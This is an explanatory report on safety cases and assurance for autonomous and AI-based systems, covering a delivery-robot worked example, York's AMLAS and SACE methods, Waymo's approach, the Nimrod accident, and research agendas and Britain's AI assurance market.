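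Google's experience also suggests that an AI introduced to advise operators may later be given direct control. Its operators asked for this change because approving every recommendation was too much work, and staff in other control rooms may well do the same. *LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated tests for controlling liquid cooling, proposes a gradual route. Developers would first train a controller in simulation and test it with real hardware, then run it in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and records what it would have done while the existing system stays in charge.

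Shadow mode is cheap and safe, and it would show how often the AI proposes something an experienced operator considers dangerous, but not how the plant would have responded to actions that nobody took. Luo and colleagues had the same problem because their old control program had produced data on only a few kinds of action. To get that evidence, an operator eventually has to let the AI make some decisions, preferably small, reversible ones at a site where conventional control can take over.

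## The safety case as a method for every sector

Developers of driverless taxis can count crashes, makers of eye-screening software can run a clinical trial, and metro builders can inspect their fences. A safety case gives them all a shared way to set out what their evidence shows. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. Industries from car-making to health care have since adopted them. Engineers are supposed to start the case early in development and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

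### From top claim to evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this robot is safe enough to cross this street". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. The top claim is usually too broad to test, so developers break it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence such as a test result to support it directly.

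Suppose a company wants its delivery robot to cross a 7-metre-wide street that has no traffic lights and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. The robot is 1 metre long, takes a second to start and moves at 1.5 metres per second, so it needs 6.3 seconds to start and clear the street. A car at the speed limit travels 85 metres in that time.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The robot is safe enough to cross this street |
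| Sub-claim on sensing | The robot detects approaching cars at least 100 metres away |
| Sub-claim on waiting | It sets off only when it detects no car within 100 metres |
| Sub-claim on crossing | It clears the street within 6.3 seconds |
| Assumption | Cars travel at 30 miles per hour or less |
| Argument | A car more than 100 metres away cannot reach the robot in time, because it covers only 85 metres |
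| Evidence | 3,000 cars detected without a miss, a check of the program's rules, and timed crossings |

Suppose the council raises the speed limit to 40 miles per hour. A car at that speed covers 113 metres in 6.3 seconds, so a car 101 metres away when the robot sets off could hit it. The test results are all still correct, but they no longer support the top claim, because the argument holds only for cars travelling at up to about 35 miles per hour.

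A change to the robot can also invalidate the safety case. If heavier parcels slow it to 1.2 metres per second, a car at the old limit covers 103 metres before the robot is clear. Because the company wrote down the speeds, an engineer can find the step that no longer holds, and the company does not need to repeat the detection tests. It could fit a sensor with a longer range, send the robot to a crossing with lights, or have the robot measure each car's speed before setting off.

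Someone still has to notice when conditions change. The robot could record the speed of passing cars and alert the company when their speed approaches 35 miles per hour, but it is harder to notice that pedestrians no longer look like those in a network's training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring for inputs unlike the training data.

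### Looking for reasons the claim might be false

The speed assumption was doubtful because many drivers break speed limits. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, meaning anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in the case. They often phrase defeaters using the word "unless". For example, the robot detects cars 100 metres away unless a parked van hides them or heavy rain shortens the sensor's range, and it clears the street in 6.3 seconds unless a wheel catches in a pothole.

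Developers can answer a defeater with new evidence, a better design or a narrower operating domain. If none of these removes it, they should record the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. Ordinary failure analysis looks for ways the machine could go wrong, while defeaters also cover mistakes in the reasoning. For example, the robot's 3,000 detections might all have taken place on dry days.

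### York's methods for learned components and whole systems

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) set out a method for producing evidence about learned components, such as a network that detects pedestrians. The method has six stages, each ending with a standard argument that developers fill in with their own evidence.

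| AMLAS stage | What the developers of a pedestrian detector must establish |
|---|---|
| Scoping | What the detector must do for the car to be safe |
| Requirements | What that means for the network's output |
| Data | That the images suit those requirements |
| Learning | That they chose and trained the network sensibly |
| Verification | That the trained network meets the requirements |
| Deployment | That it still does so inside the car |

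The requirements stage is the hardest to get right. In one of the guidance's examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The network draws a box around each person, so the developers express "correct position" as a limit on the box, which may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. On its own, this is a poor safety requirement, because a network that draws no boxes would satisfy it. The developers must also limit how many pedestrians the network may miss.

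AMLAS covers only the learned component, and its users must already have safety requirements for the whole system, including an acceptable level of risk. The method was designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, 2025) adapts it to programs that learn by trial and error, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding.

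A safety case can take considerable work even for a single component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system and counts 34 resulting pieces of safety evidence. A small company might reasonably want to know which contribute most to safety, but AMLAS does not rank them.

The York group has a companion method, SACE, for the complete machine. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the system is safe enough throughout its working life, then splits this into one claim about operation inside the operating domain and another about what happens outside it. Developers must therefore show that the machine recognises the boundary, crosses it safely and keeps the risk low beyond it. For the delivery robot, that might mean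 showing that it detects snow and returns to the pavement.

SACE has eight stages, which run from defining the operating domain and finding hazardous situations, through requirements and design, to failures, operation outside the domain and verification. Much of the guidance concerns assumptions that developers fail to notice. For example, an office robot's domain description might list "doors" without specifying their material, although lidar may not detect glass doors. Listing only "people" in the description for a shuttle bus may hide differences between adults and children that matter for safety.

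Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every situation on an urban street. SACE also leaves the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others, covers only work done before deployment, and deals with one machine at a time. Because of that last limit, it would not cover the many simultaneous requests from Waymo's taxis during the 2025 San Francisco blackout.

### Cars that take instructions

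Newer driving systems add a hazard that the original York methods did not address. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a passenger's instructions, and produces driving actions and explanations in words. If a passenger tells the car to reverse, the car must check that nobody is behind it before reversing.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) develops two reusable arguments for these systems, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. The paper uses both to build a safety case for SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator. The hazard analysis covers nine situations, such as overtaking, changing lanes and stopping at an intersection. The same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, so a fixed list of forbidden words would not be enough.

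Yu and colleagues demonstrate how to write the case, but they did not measure how often SimLingo refuses a dangerous instruction. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it obeys fewer than one in 1,000, a developer would have to give it about 3,000 varied dangerous instructions and see it refuse them all. Even then, the claim would apply only to the simulator, where the case assumes that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Real pedestrians react to the car, and passengers may rephrase an instruction until it works.

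### UL 4600 and Waymo's approach

The best-known standard for safety cases in driverless vehicles is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Phil Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists the topics a safety case must cover and requires an independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a particular sensor, test or number of miles driven. Developers set the acceptable level of risk in their own safety cases. This lets the standard apply to very different vehicles, but two developers can follow it and accept different levels of risk.

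*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo builds its safety case. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from the car industry's standards. Beneath it, Waymo sorts hazards into three groups and sets criteria for each that the evidence must meet. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's hardware and software, such as a failed sensor. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, and would include passing a stopped school bus. Operational hazards come from running the service, and would include a surge of requests to remote staff.

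Waymo then checks whether the case is credible. Reviewers examine whether the argument covers everything it should, whether the methods behind each piece of evidence are trustworthy, and whether staff did the work as described. The case covers the whole taxi service, including remote assistance. That is the right scope, since a remote worker's wrong answer later led a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin.

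Waymo has published its method but not the safety case itself, and describes the document as "a methods paper, not a results paper". Outsiders can see that Waymo considers behavioural hazards, but not whether it had a sub-claim about school buses, what evidence supported any such claim, or whether anyone re-examined it before the August 2025 update. The crash record is public, but it mostly tests the top claim, and outsiders cannot see most of the sub-claims.

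### Military aircraft and medicine

The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) applies to AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It lists AMLAS, a method developed partly around driverless cars, among the guidance that developers should consider, and keeps the existing requirement for a safety case covering the whole air system.

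The Military Aviation Authority also says that the risks of AI are hard to quantify, and that it cannot yet prescribe a solution without changes to the system's architecture. It therefore recommends that early projects train a network, freeze it and use it within a defined operating domain, with conventionally built monitors to limit what it can do. After the aircraft enters service, developers must keep looking for evidence that it is unsafe. So the regulator could use the same form of argument for military aircraft, but AMLAS alone did not give it enough evidence to rely on a network without a backup.

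AMLAS also fits much of the IDx-DR eye-screening trial. Its guidance uses cancer screening to show that developers must state which imaging devices the software accepts and how closely a clinician checks the output. IDx-DR's maker changed an assumption of this kind when it switched to a handheld camera, so a new study was the proper response. AMLAS would be harder to apply to Doctronic's prescription chatbot, because the method starts from an acceptable level of risk and Utah's published plan for the chatbot had no pass mark. A safety case would have shown that the pass mark was missing, but could not have supplied one.

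In *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) report that developers have applied AMLAS in health care, cars and aerospace. This shows that the method can be used in several sectors, but not that the resulting systems are safer.

Regulators agree on much of what a safety case should contain. At the Manchester workshop described by Abeywickrama and colleagues, regulators wanted cases for inspection robots to state their assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and show that the safety system is independent of the AI. They also wanted the amount of evidence to match the complexity of the task, which leaves each regulator to decide how much evidence is enough.

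Support for safety cases is not universal even within aviation. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes NASA researchers who consider them the most suitable basis for certifying increasingly autonomous aircraft, but notes that EASA's machine learning guidance at the time did not explicitly mention them.

Developers of general-purpose AI models have also taken up safety cases, though the method suits these models less well. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of the models' abilities only after training, and that a supplier may update a model without the knowledge of the company using it. Feakins and colleagues object that many of these safety cases rely only on tests before release having found nothing dangerous. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development,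 not simply because it did not crash when tested.

### Cases that contain only good news

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. They may also write the case after the design is finished, when problems are expensive to fix.

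Favarò and colleagues cite Leveson's criticism and hope that publishing Waymo's method will counter it. Publication helps a little, because a company that has announced its criteria cannot quietly change them. But outsiders still cannot see which unfavourable results the company left out.

Defeaters are a better reply because they make somebody responsible for finding problems. They work only if people record them properly. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that current records are often poor and that many defeaters in the published literature amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". From 46 papers and their own experience, they drew up 16 criteria for a good record, such as who raised the objection, what it assumes and what risk remains, and turned these into a standard card.

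One worked example concerns a drone that combines radio signals, radar and cameras to avoid other aircraft. The safety case was based on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable, but when the sensors disagreed, the software sometimes switched back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing towards the sun, but the card also lists radar clutter as a trigger, which the remedy would not prevent. A reviewer can spot this mismatch quickly because the card puts the cause and the remedy side by side.

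Gohar and colleagues completed cards for this drone and for a molecular device, and released 12 more from seven systems. They have not yet tested whether reviewers find more flaws with the cards than without them. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company answers a long list of minor objections but leaves out the serious ones, which could make a weak case look thorough.

Outside reviewers have less reason to do this. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and spent several days watching the remote assistance workers. They found that the safety case programme followed an industry consortium's guidance and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

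The school bus fault became known shortly before the announcement, and the remote worker's wrong answer in Austin followed two months later. These events show how little a successful audit of procedures can guarantee about a particular hazard. They do not prove that the auditors made a mistake, because the auditors checked Waymo's procedures and not every conclusion those procedures produced. A more demanding review would let outsiders choose some sub-claims, inspect the raw evidence and publish the defeaters they found.

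### The Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. More than 40 per cent of the hazards remained open when the manufacturer, BAE Systems, handed over its work.

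Safety engineers call this "paper safety". A signed document exists, but writing it has not changed the aircraft or how anyone uses it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the safety case in a shorter, more practical form called a "risk case". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

Feakins and colleagues reply that paper safety results from doing safety cases badly. In a good one, the argument reflects risk management that engineers have carried out from the beginning, and they keep revising the argument during service. This is a fair description of good practice, but it only partly answers the criticism. The Nimrod's case also looked like a safety case, and officials accepted it. A regulator needs some way to tell good cases from bad ones before an accident, such as asking which design changes the case led to. If it led to none, the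 analysis was probably superficial unless the design was already excellent.

Checking a safety case is also laborious. *ACCESS* (2024) describes the process as often informal, manual and prone to error, because reviewers must also examine the engineering documents the case depends on. It proposes building the case around linked engineering models, and demonstrates this on an underwater vehicle whose safety controller comes with mathematical proofs. Such links could help to find out-of-date evidence, but they cannot show that the engineers considered the right hazards.

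Language models could make the paperwork problem worse by making documents easy to produce. Yu and colleagues list several projects from 2024 and 2025 in which such models draft safety cases or look for defeaters. One, whose title includes the question "are we there yet?", tried to generate a case for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Yu and colleagues still built their own SimLingo case by hand.

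Using a model to look for defeaters is probably safer than using it to draft the argument. If it suggests 50 objections and 40 are useless, an engineer loses an afternoon but may gain ten good ones. But if it drafts a fluent argument with one false step, a busy reviewer may approve it. Using the same model to write a case and then criticise it would also make the criticism seem more independent than it is, because the model could overlook the same hazard both times.

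### How much confidence a case deserves

A finished safety case rarely includes a probability that its top claim is true. Suppose the top claim needs ten sub-claims to hold, and reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If no two sub-claims can be false together, the chance is only 50 per cent, and if the doubts all have the same cause, it could be as high as 95 per cent. A reviewer who checks each sub-claim separately could therefore approve a case whose top claim is only 50 or 60 per cent likely to be true.

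The figure matters because the conservative Bayesian method for judging driverless cars depends on the assessor's starting belief, and the safety case is the natural source of that belief. But Gohar and colleagues warn that people can adjust such numbers until they look good.

Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International responded in 2020 with an approach called Assurance 2.0. They want each step of the argument to be as close to a logical deduction as possible, so that doubt lies mainly in the evidence and the assumptions, where reviewers can examine it. Developers must search for defeaters until no credible one remains that would change the decision. According to Gohar and colleagues, Assurance 2.0 also requires critics to state the reasons and premises behind a challenge, because nobody can evaluate or rebut it otherwise.

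In the robot example, this would turn a vague worry about fast cars into the claim that some cars exceed 35 miles per hour on this street, which the company can check with a speed camera. The approach makes doubts easier to see and settle, but it does not supply the missing probability. Someone still has to judge when the search has gone on long enough, and any search could miss a hazard such as the pedestrian in a furry animal costume.

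Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) accept in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that assurance still offers less for AI than for conventional safety-critical systems. They trace the gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the assurance argument and propose combining several extensions to current practice, which they expect to reduce the gaps but not close them.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

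The evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is thin. Dangerous industries have used them for decades, but those industries also improved their designs, training and inspections over the same period. Airliners became extremely safe while their software developers mostly followed DO-178C and its predecessors, which do not require an explicit safety case.

Researchers could test whether safety cases help reviewers find design flaws, even though a fair comparison of accident rates isn't possible. The usual defence for the lack of a comparison is that serious accidents are rare and no country would let half its nuclear plants operate without a safety case as an experiment. But researchers could take a real design, plant 20 known flaws in it and give it to two groups of reviewers, one with a safety case and one with the same evidence in an ordinary set of reports. If the first group found 15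 flaws and the second found 10, regulators would have a reason to require safety cases. If the first group found fewer than the second, the polished argument might be making reviewers less critical, as Leveson fears. The same experiment could test defeater cards and safety cases drafted by language models.

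## Research agendas since 2020 and what came of them

Experiments on whether safety cases work, like most research on assurance, would need funding. In 2020, Topcu and colleagues found no coordinated American programme for this research and called for a national strategy and a network of institutes on autonomy. Six years later, neither seems to exist. Britain had already begun funding something similar on a modest budget.

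### What happened to the American call

There is no public sign that NITRD and the Computing Research Association formed the working group that Topcu and colleagues asked for, or that an agency adopted the idea of a network of institutes. Officials may have discussed the idea privately, but an operating network would be hard to overlook.

Later requests also suggest that nobody filled the gap. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute think tank, Carchidi (2026) asked federal bodies, including NITRD's subcommittee, to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years. The money would go to safety-critical "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Carchidi also proposed a new research institute costing $80 million to $100 million. No agency has committed the money.

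American funders did pay for parts of the work under other names. In 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had supported the 2020 report, launched a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The programme had a planned budget of $20 million and addressed learned components, one of the eight barriers. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme was also relevant, but it began in 2017, so it could not have been a response to the report.

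By 2023, the NSF had also funded 25 national AI research institutes at a cost of about $500 million. They formed a network of sorts, but they focused on subjects such as farming, weather and education rather than the assurance of autonomous machines. Johns Hopkins University's Institute for Assured Autonomy already existed when its staff attended the workshops.

### Britain's programmes

The £12 million Assuring Autonomy International Programme began at the University of York in 2018, in partnership with the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. It funded trial projects in several industries and developed AMLAS and SACE, York's methods for building safety cases. In 2024, the same partners followed it with the £10 million Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

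UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, ran a larger programme called Trustworthy Autonomous Systems from 2020 to 2024. It cost £33 million and had a central hub, led by the University of Southampton, and research groups at other universities, called nodes, which each worked on a subject such as verifiability, security, trust or regulation. The programme was close to the network that Topcu and colleagues wanted, although UKRI had planned it independently. UKRI's next large investment, the £31 million Responsible AI UK, covered AI in general.

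The three programmes on autonomous systems cost about £55 million in total, roughly a twentieth of what Carchidi wanted the United States to spend. The York programme had at least one traceable effect. Britain's military aviation regulator now lists AMLAS among the guidance developers should consider. This shows that a fairly small grant can influence practice, but nobody has measured whether the resulting systems are safer.

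In Germany too, SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability* describes plans for a joint national research centre on AI in safety-critical applications. It argues that companies will lose customers and markets because of doubts about safety.

### The National Academies on the safety gap

The 2025 National Academies study came from a committee chaired by George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania. It covers machine learning in physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, as the field stood at the end of 2024. It does not cover chatbots, privacy or fairness.

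Its best-known finding is that image-recognition networks fall far short of the 10⁻⁹ error rate expected of safety-critical systems. The National Academies put the best algorithm's accuracy on ImageNet at 97.0 per cent. Taken literally, this means the algorithm's error rate would have to fall by a factor of 30 million.

The 97.0 per cent figure comes from a 2019 paper and is the share of cases in which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Newer networks do better, but eliminating nine out of ten errors would only reduce the gap from 30-million-fold to three-million-fold.

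The committee therefore wants engineers to design systems that are safer than their learned parts, for example by adding other sensors. Suppose a camera network misses 3 per cent of obstacles, while radar and lidar each miss one in 1,000. If they failed independently, all three would miss the same obstacle about three times in 100 million. That rate is far lower than the camera network's but still 30 times the target, and fog could easily impair the camera and the lidar together.

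A network could also report its uncertainty, so that a car slows down when the network is unsure. To reach 10⁻⁹ this way, the network could be confident in only about one in 30 million of its mistakes. Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by giving a set of possible labels instead of just one. For a clear photograph, the set might contain only "fox squirrel", while for a blurred one it might contain several animals. Engineers can tune the method so that the set contains the right label 99 per cent of the time, but this holds only if new pictures resemble those used for tuning.

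The National Academies list ten research gaps, which fall into five areas.

| Area | What researchers need to develop |
|---|---|
| Data | Tools for specifying and collecting training data; public test sets for safety-critical tasks |
| Learning | Algorithms that control risk in each scenario; ways to stop networks learning misleading shortcuts |
| Explanation and uncertainty | Explanations that scale to large networks; general ways to express uncertainty; ways to check that it is accurate |
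| Verification | Proofs that work for larger networks, and alternatives to simply scaling up current methods |
| Evaluation | Tests of complete systems throughout their lives; measures and limits for particular tasks |

The work on scenarios would change which network is judged best. Suppose network A misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night, while network B misses one in 1,000 at any time. If 5 per cent of encounters happen at night, A misses about 6 in 10,000 overall and B misses 10, so A scores better on an ordinary benchmark. In winter, when perhaps 30 per cent happen at night, A misses about 31 in 10,000 and B still misses 10. The committee wants developers to keep risk below a limit across a range of such conditions. It warns that a single network trained this way may be too cautious, and suggests combining several networks or switching between them.

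A shortcut is a pattern that works in the training data for the wrong reason. The image-recognition system described at the 2019 workshop, which struggled with bare legs, may have learned a shortcut from pictures taken in winter. Developers can change the data to remove shortcuts they anticipate, but finding the others is still laborious.

The committee considers verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind the networks used for perception. It says existing methods cannot feasibly provide meaningful safety guarantees for large language models. Researchers mostly test how well an algorithm performs in expected conditions, and have done little to evaluate how complete machines recover from unexpected ones.

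The committee's most practical recommendation, which needs no scientific breakthrough, is to have an independent body analyse accidents and near misses and to make companies fix the known causes in systems already in use. Such a body could investigate incidents like Waymo's school bus violations before anyone is hurt. However, the committee does not rank its ten research gaps or estimate their costs, so funders would have to decide which to address first.

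### Eleven machines and a long roadmap

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* came out in June 2026, two years after the workshop it describes. The 30 participants met for five days at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands. They came mainly from two research communities, one that uses mathematical methods to check software and another that builds robots and decision-making programs. Eleven case studies guided their discussions.

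| Case study | What the machine does | Main open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Space debris | Grasps a drifting object and pulls it in | Results from simulation may not hold on real hardware |
| Mine inspection | A drone flies home if it loses its signal | Little evidence from harsh underground conditions |
| Emergency triage | Suggests diagnoses and tests to hospital staff | No evaluation with real patients |
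| Warehouse contest | Robots move and assemble goods near a person | Applying the results to real factories |
| Underwater inspection | Follows a pipe or cable along the seabed | The vehicle can observe only part of its surroundings |
| Road traffic | Resolves conflicts between vehicles | Abstract models are far from real driving |
| Home help | Follows household rules, some written by users | Homes and their occupants vary |
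| Table assembly | Hands a table leg to a person | The method has worked only on a narrow task |
| Firefighting | A drone finds and sprays a fire on a building | Unreliable detection and permission to fly |
| Nuclear inspection | Photographs radioactive areas | Showing that the evidence is good enough |
| Army exercise | Robots help soldiers advance undetected | Deciding what the robots may do alone |

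The debris project shows why researchers worry about the difference between models and reality. Its team wrote 20 requirements, such as choosing a good grasping point and avoiding a collision. They checked some mathematically and used run-time monitors for others, then deliberately introduced faults. The monitors detected the faults, but the physical tests revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

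One group at the workshop scored case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics. Every case study scored 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for how much it would change. But the scores for regulation and for how quickly a person would have to take over both ranged from 1 to 5. The scores were subjective, but they suggest that very different machines share some obstacles and not others.

Eight of the 11 case studies do not depend mainly on machine learning. This makes the collection useful for studying requirements, rules and human interaction, but less representative of driverless cars, whose perception depends on neural networks. Elsewhere, the report gives good examples of perception errors. Mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may do little harm, but mistaking it for a 30 mph sign could be dangerous, so a single error rate is not enough to judge safety. A system may also mistake a picture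 of a person on the side of a bus for a pedestrian who is crossing the road.

Much of the report concerns how to combine different kinds of evidence. Engineers can specify the assumptions and guarantees for each component. For example, a camera system might be required to locate obstacles to within 10 centimetres in daylight, and a steering program to avoid any obstacle located that accurately. Engineers can then check each component by the method that suits it best. But nobody has a general way to calculate how much confidence a mathematical proof, a simulation and a road test provide together, or even to ensure that they all concern the same property.

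Participants drew up the roadmap by filling in a blank timeline in three groups. The organisers combined the answers and added possible results for three periods:

- Within 10 years: standard test cases, shared terminology, scoring methods and templates for evidence.
- In 10 to 20 years: languages for stating what components guarantee, automatic generation of monitors, reusable safety arguments and tools that work together.
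- After more than 20 years: machines that verify themselves, certified neuro-symbolic systems and broad acceptance by regulators.

Parts of this timetable look far too slow. York published reusable safety arguments for learned components in 2021, and driverless taxis had driven hundreds of millions of miles by the time the roadmap came out. Broad acceptance across many industries is a more ambitious goal than approval of one taxi service, but regulators cannot wait 20 years to decide what evidence they want.

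### What changed between the agendas

The table compares the priorities of the 2020 workshops, the National Academies study and the 2026 report.

| Priority | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise requirements | Yes | Yes, mainly for training data | Yes, with new specification languages |
| Checks after release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training engineers | Yes | Yes, through graduate courses | Not among the planned results |
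| Security | A precondition for assurance | A risk, but not one of the ten gaps | A desired quality, but not a planned result |
| Privacy and social effects | Yes | Outside the scope | Discussed, but not a planned result |
| Network of institutes | Main recommendation | No | No |
| Shortcuts and measures of uncertainty | Barely mentioned | Three of the ten gaps | Uncertainty only |
| Large language models | No | Yes | Mainly their energy use |
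| Machines that verify themselves | No | No | Long-term goal |

The recurring priorities are mostly technical, and their persistence suggests that researchers have not solved the underlying problems. Security is the most worrying omission from the later lists, because an attacker can invalidate evidence about accidental failures. Privacy and social effects disappeared partly because the National Academies had a narrower task, so their absence does not mean experts stopped caring about them.

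### Rethink assurance or extend it

Topcu and colleagues called for rethinking assurance rather than merely repurposing existing practices. On this view, open environments and learned components undermine the existing process, so improving its documentation will not help.

The opposing view is that safety engineers already know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, for example by adding independent sensors, restricting the operating domain or using a monitor. The National Academies largely take this approach, since they keep the demanding failure target and expect the whole system to meet it. They still call for a "new engineering discipline" that combines machine learning with systems engineering.

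The study is not entirely consistent on this point. It finds that developers must redesign learned components to keep "verified levels of accuracy throughout their entire operational domain", but then accepts that these components will never be perfect and that the system must allow for it. Meeting the accuracy standard would require a breakthrough in machine learning, while allowing for imperfect components mostly requires good design. Carchidi goes further than the committee and doubts that machine learning can meet the standard without other kinds of AI.

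The slogans exaggerate the disagreement. Topcu and colleagues themselves praised the transparency of three existing standards, including UL 4600 for driverless vehicles and ASTM's F3269 for aircraft monitors. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* calls for a "step change" in verification but concedes that many of its points also apply to conventional systems and that some problems need only wider use of known techniques.

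Experience so far favours extending existing methods wherever engineers can define the danger and provide a safe response. Fighter jets with ground-collision monitors, driverless metros and the IDx-DR eye test all relied on familiar engineering or clinical methods. The case for rethinking those methods is strongest for open-ended tasks, such as recognising anything that might appear on a street or advising patients who can type anything. Funders could reasonably support both approaches, but only extending existing methods is likely to help a regulator who has to decide next year.

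### Who writes the agendas

Researchers wrote most of these agendas, which tend to recommend more research. The recommendations may be right, but people who might work in a proposed institute are poorly placed to judge whether funding it is the best use of public money. The same money might do more good if spent on an accident database or more staff for a regulator.

Regulators had a small part in the 2020 workshops. The attendance list in Topcu and colleagues includes three people from the Department of Transportation and one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who attended only the first meeting. Nobody is listed under the FAA, the road-safety regulator NHTSA or the medical regulator FDA. Only 11 of the 75 attendees went to all three workshops, and most of them were organisers, their staff or university researchers.

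Of the 31 organisers and participants named in the 2026 report, 29 worked at universities, one at a company and one at a French state research laboratory. Six were from Manchester and four from York. The report emphasises the need to convince regulators but lists none among its participants. It does not name a funder.

By contrast, regulators at the Manchester workshop described by Abeywickrama and colleagues set out the evidence they wanted. A research agenda that began with such requests would probably be easier to put into practice, though it might overlook problems that regulators have not yet encountered.

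The National Academies committee heard from university researchers and from companies such as Microsoft, Bosch and the AI developer Anthropic. Two of its speakers, Missy Cummings and Phil Koopman, had also taken part in the 2019 workshop. Agreement between the agendas is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

People who would live with autonomous systems had even less say in the priorities. The 2020 attendance list includes a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, but no trade union, patients' group or organisation for pedestrians. A lorry driver or a blind pedestrian might have ranked the priorities differently. Topcu and colleagues did, however, want the public to help specify and assess autonomous systems.

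None of the three agendas sets a target that would show whether it had succeeded. The 2020 report called for ways to measure progress, but the 2026 report still lists scoring methods as future work and says its roadmap needs more clearly defined results. The annual competition for neural network verification is a partial exception, because it tests rival programs on the same problems. Funders could also track how long it takes to approve a retrained network, or how many planted faults reviewers find in a safety case. These measures would be imperfect, but they would show whether five more years of research had made a practical difference.

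### Britain's market for assurance

Britain has since tried to expand assurance by developing a market for it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) aims to help independent firms check other companies' AI. It covers all kinds of AI, so the same firm might assess both recruitment software and delivery robots.

The department counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thinks this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are removed, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that a director of the trade association techUK predicted six-fold growth over the next decade, which would give about a third of the department's figure.

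ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) reports that the British government considered three ways to guarantee the quality of AI assurance. It has begun by trying to create a recognised profession. A consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing, started work in 2026 for an initial one-year term. It is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a guide to the information assessors need from developers. Its founding members include Britain's standards and accreditation bodies, but none of the regulators of aircraft, medicines or workplace safety.

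The roadmap also promised an innovation fund, worth £11 million according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). techUK's *One year on* (2026) shows that the fund was only just opening for applications a year later. The market still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to enforce standards. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to help make assessors' claims comparable. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, so its successor will decide how much of the plan to keep.

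A market has advantages over a research programme. Customers keep paying after a grant ends, and techUK reports growing demand from investors, insurers and buyers of AI. An insurer that would have to pay for accidents has good reason to want an honest assessment.

The developer usually chooses and pays the assessor, and may look for a lenient one. Suppose each assessor has a 70 per cent chance of rejecting an unsafe product. A developer that tries four assessors who judge independently, and publishes only the best result, has a 76 per cent chance of getting an unsafe product approved at least once. Regulators could prevent this by assigning the assessor or requiring developers to disclose every assessment, but a voluntary code of ethics cannot enforce either measure.

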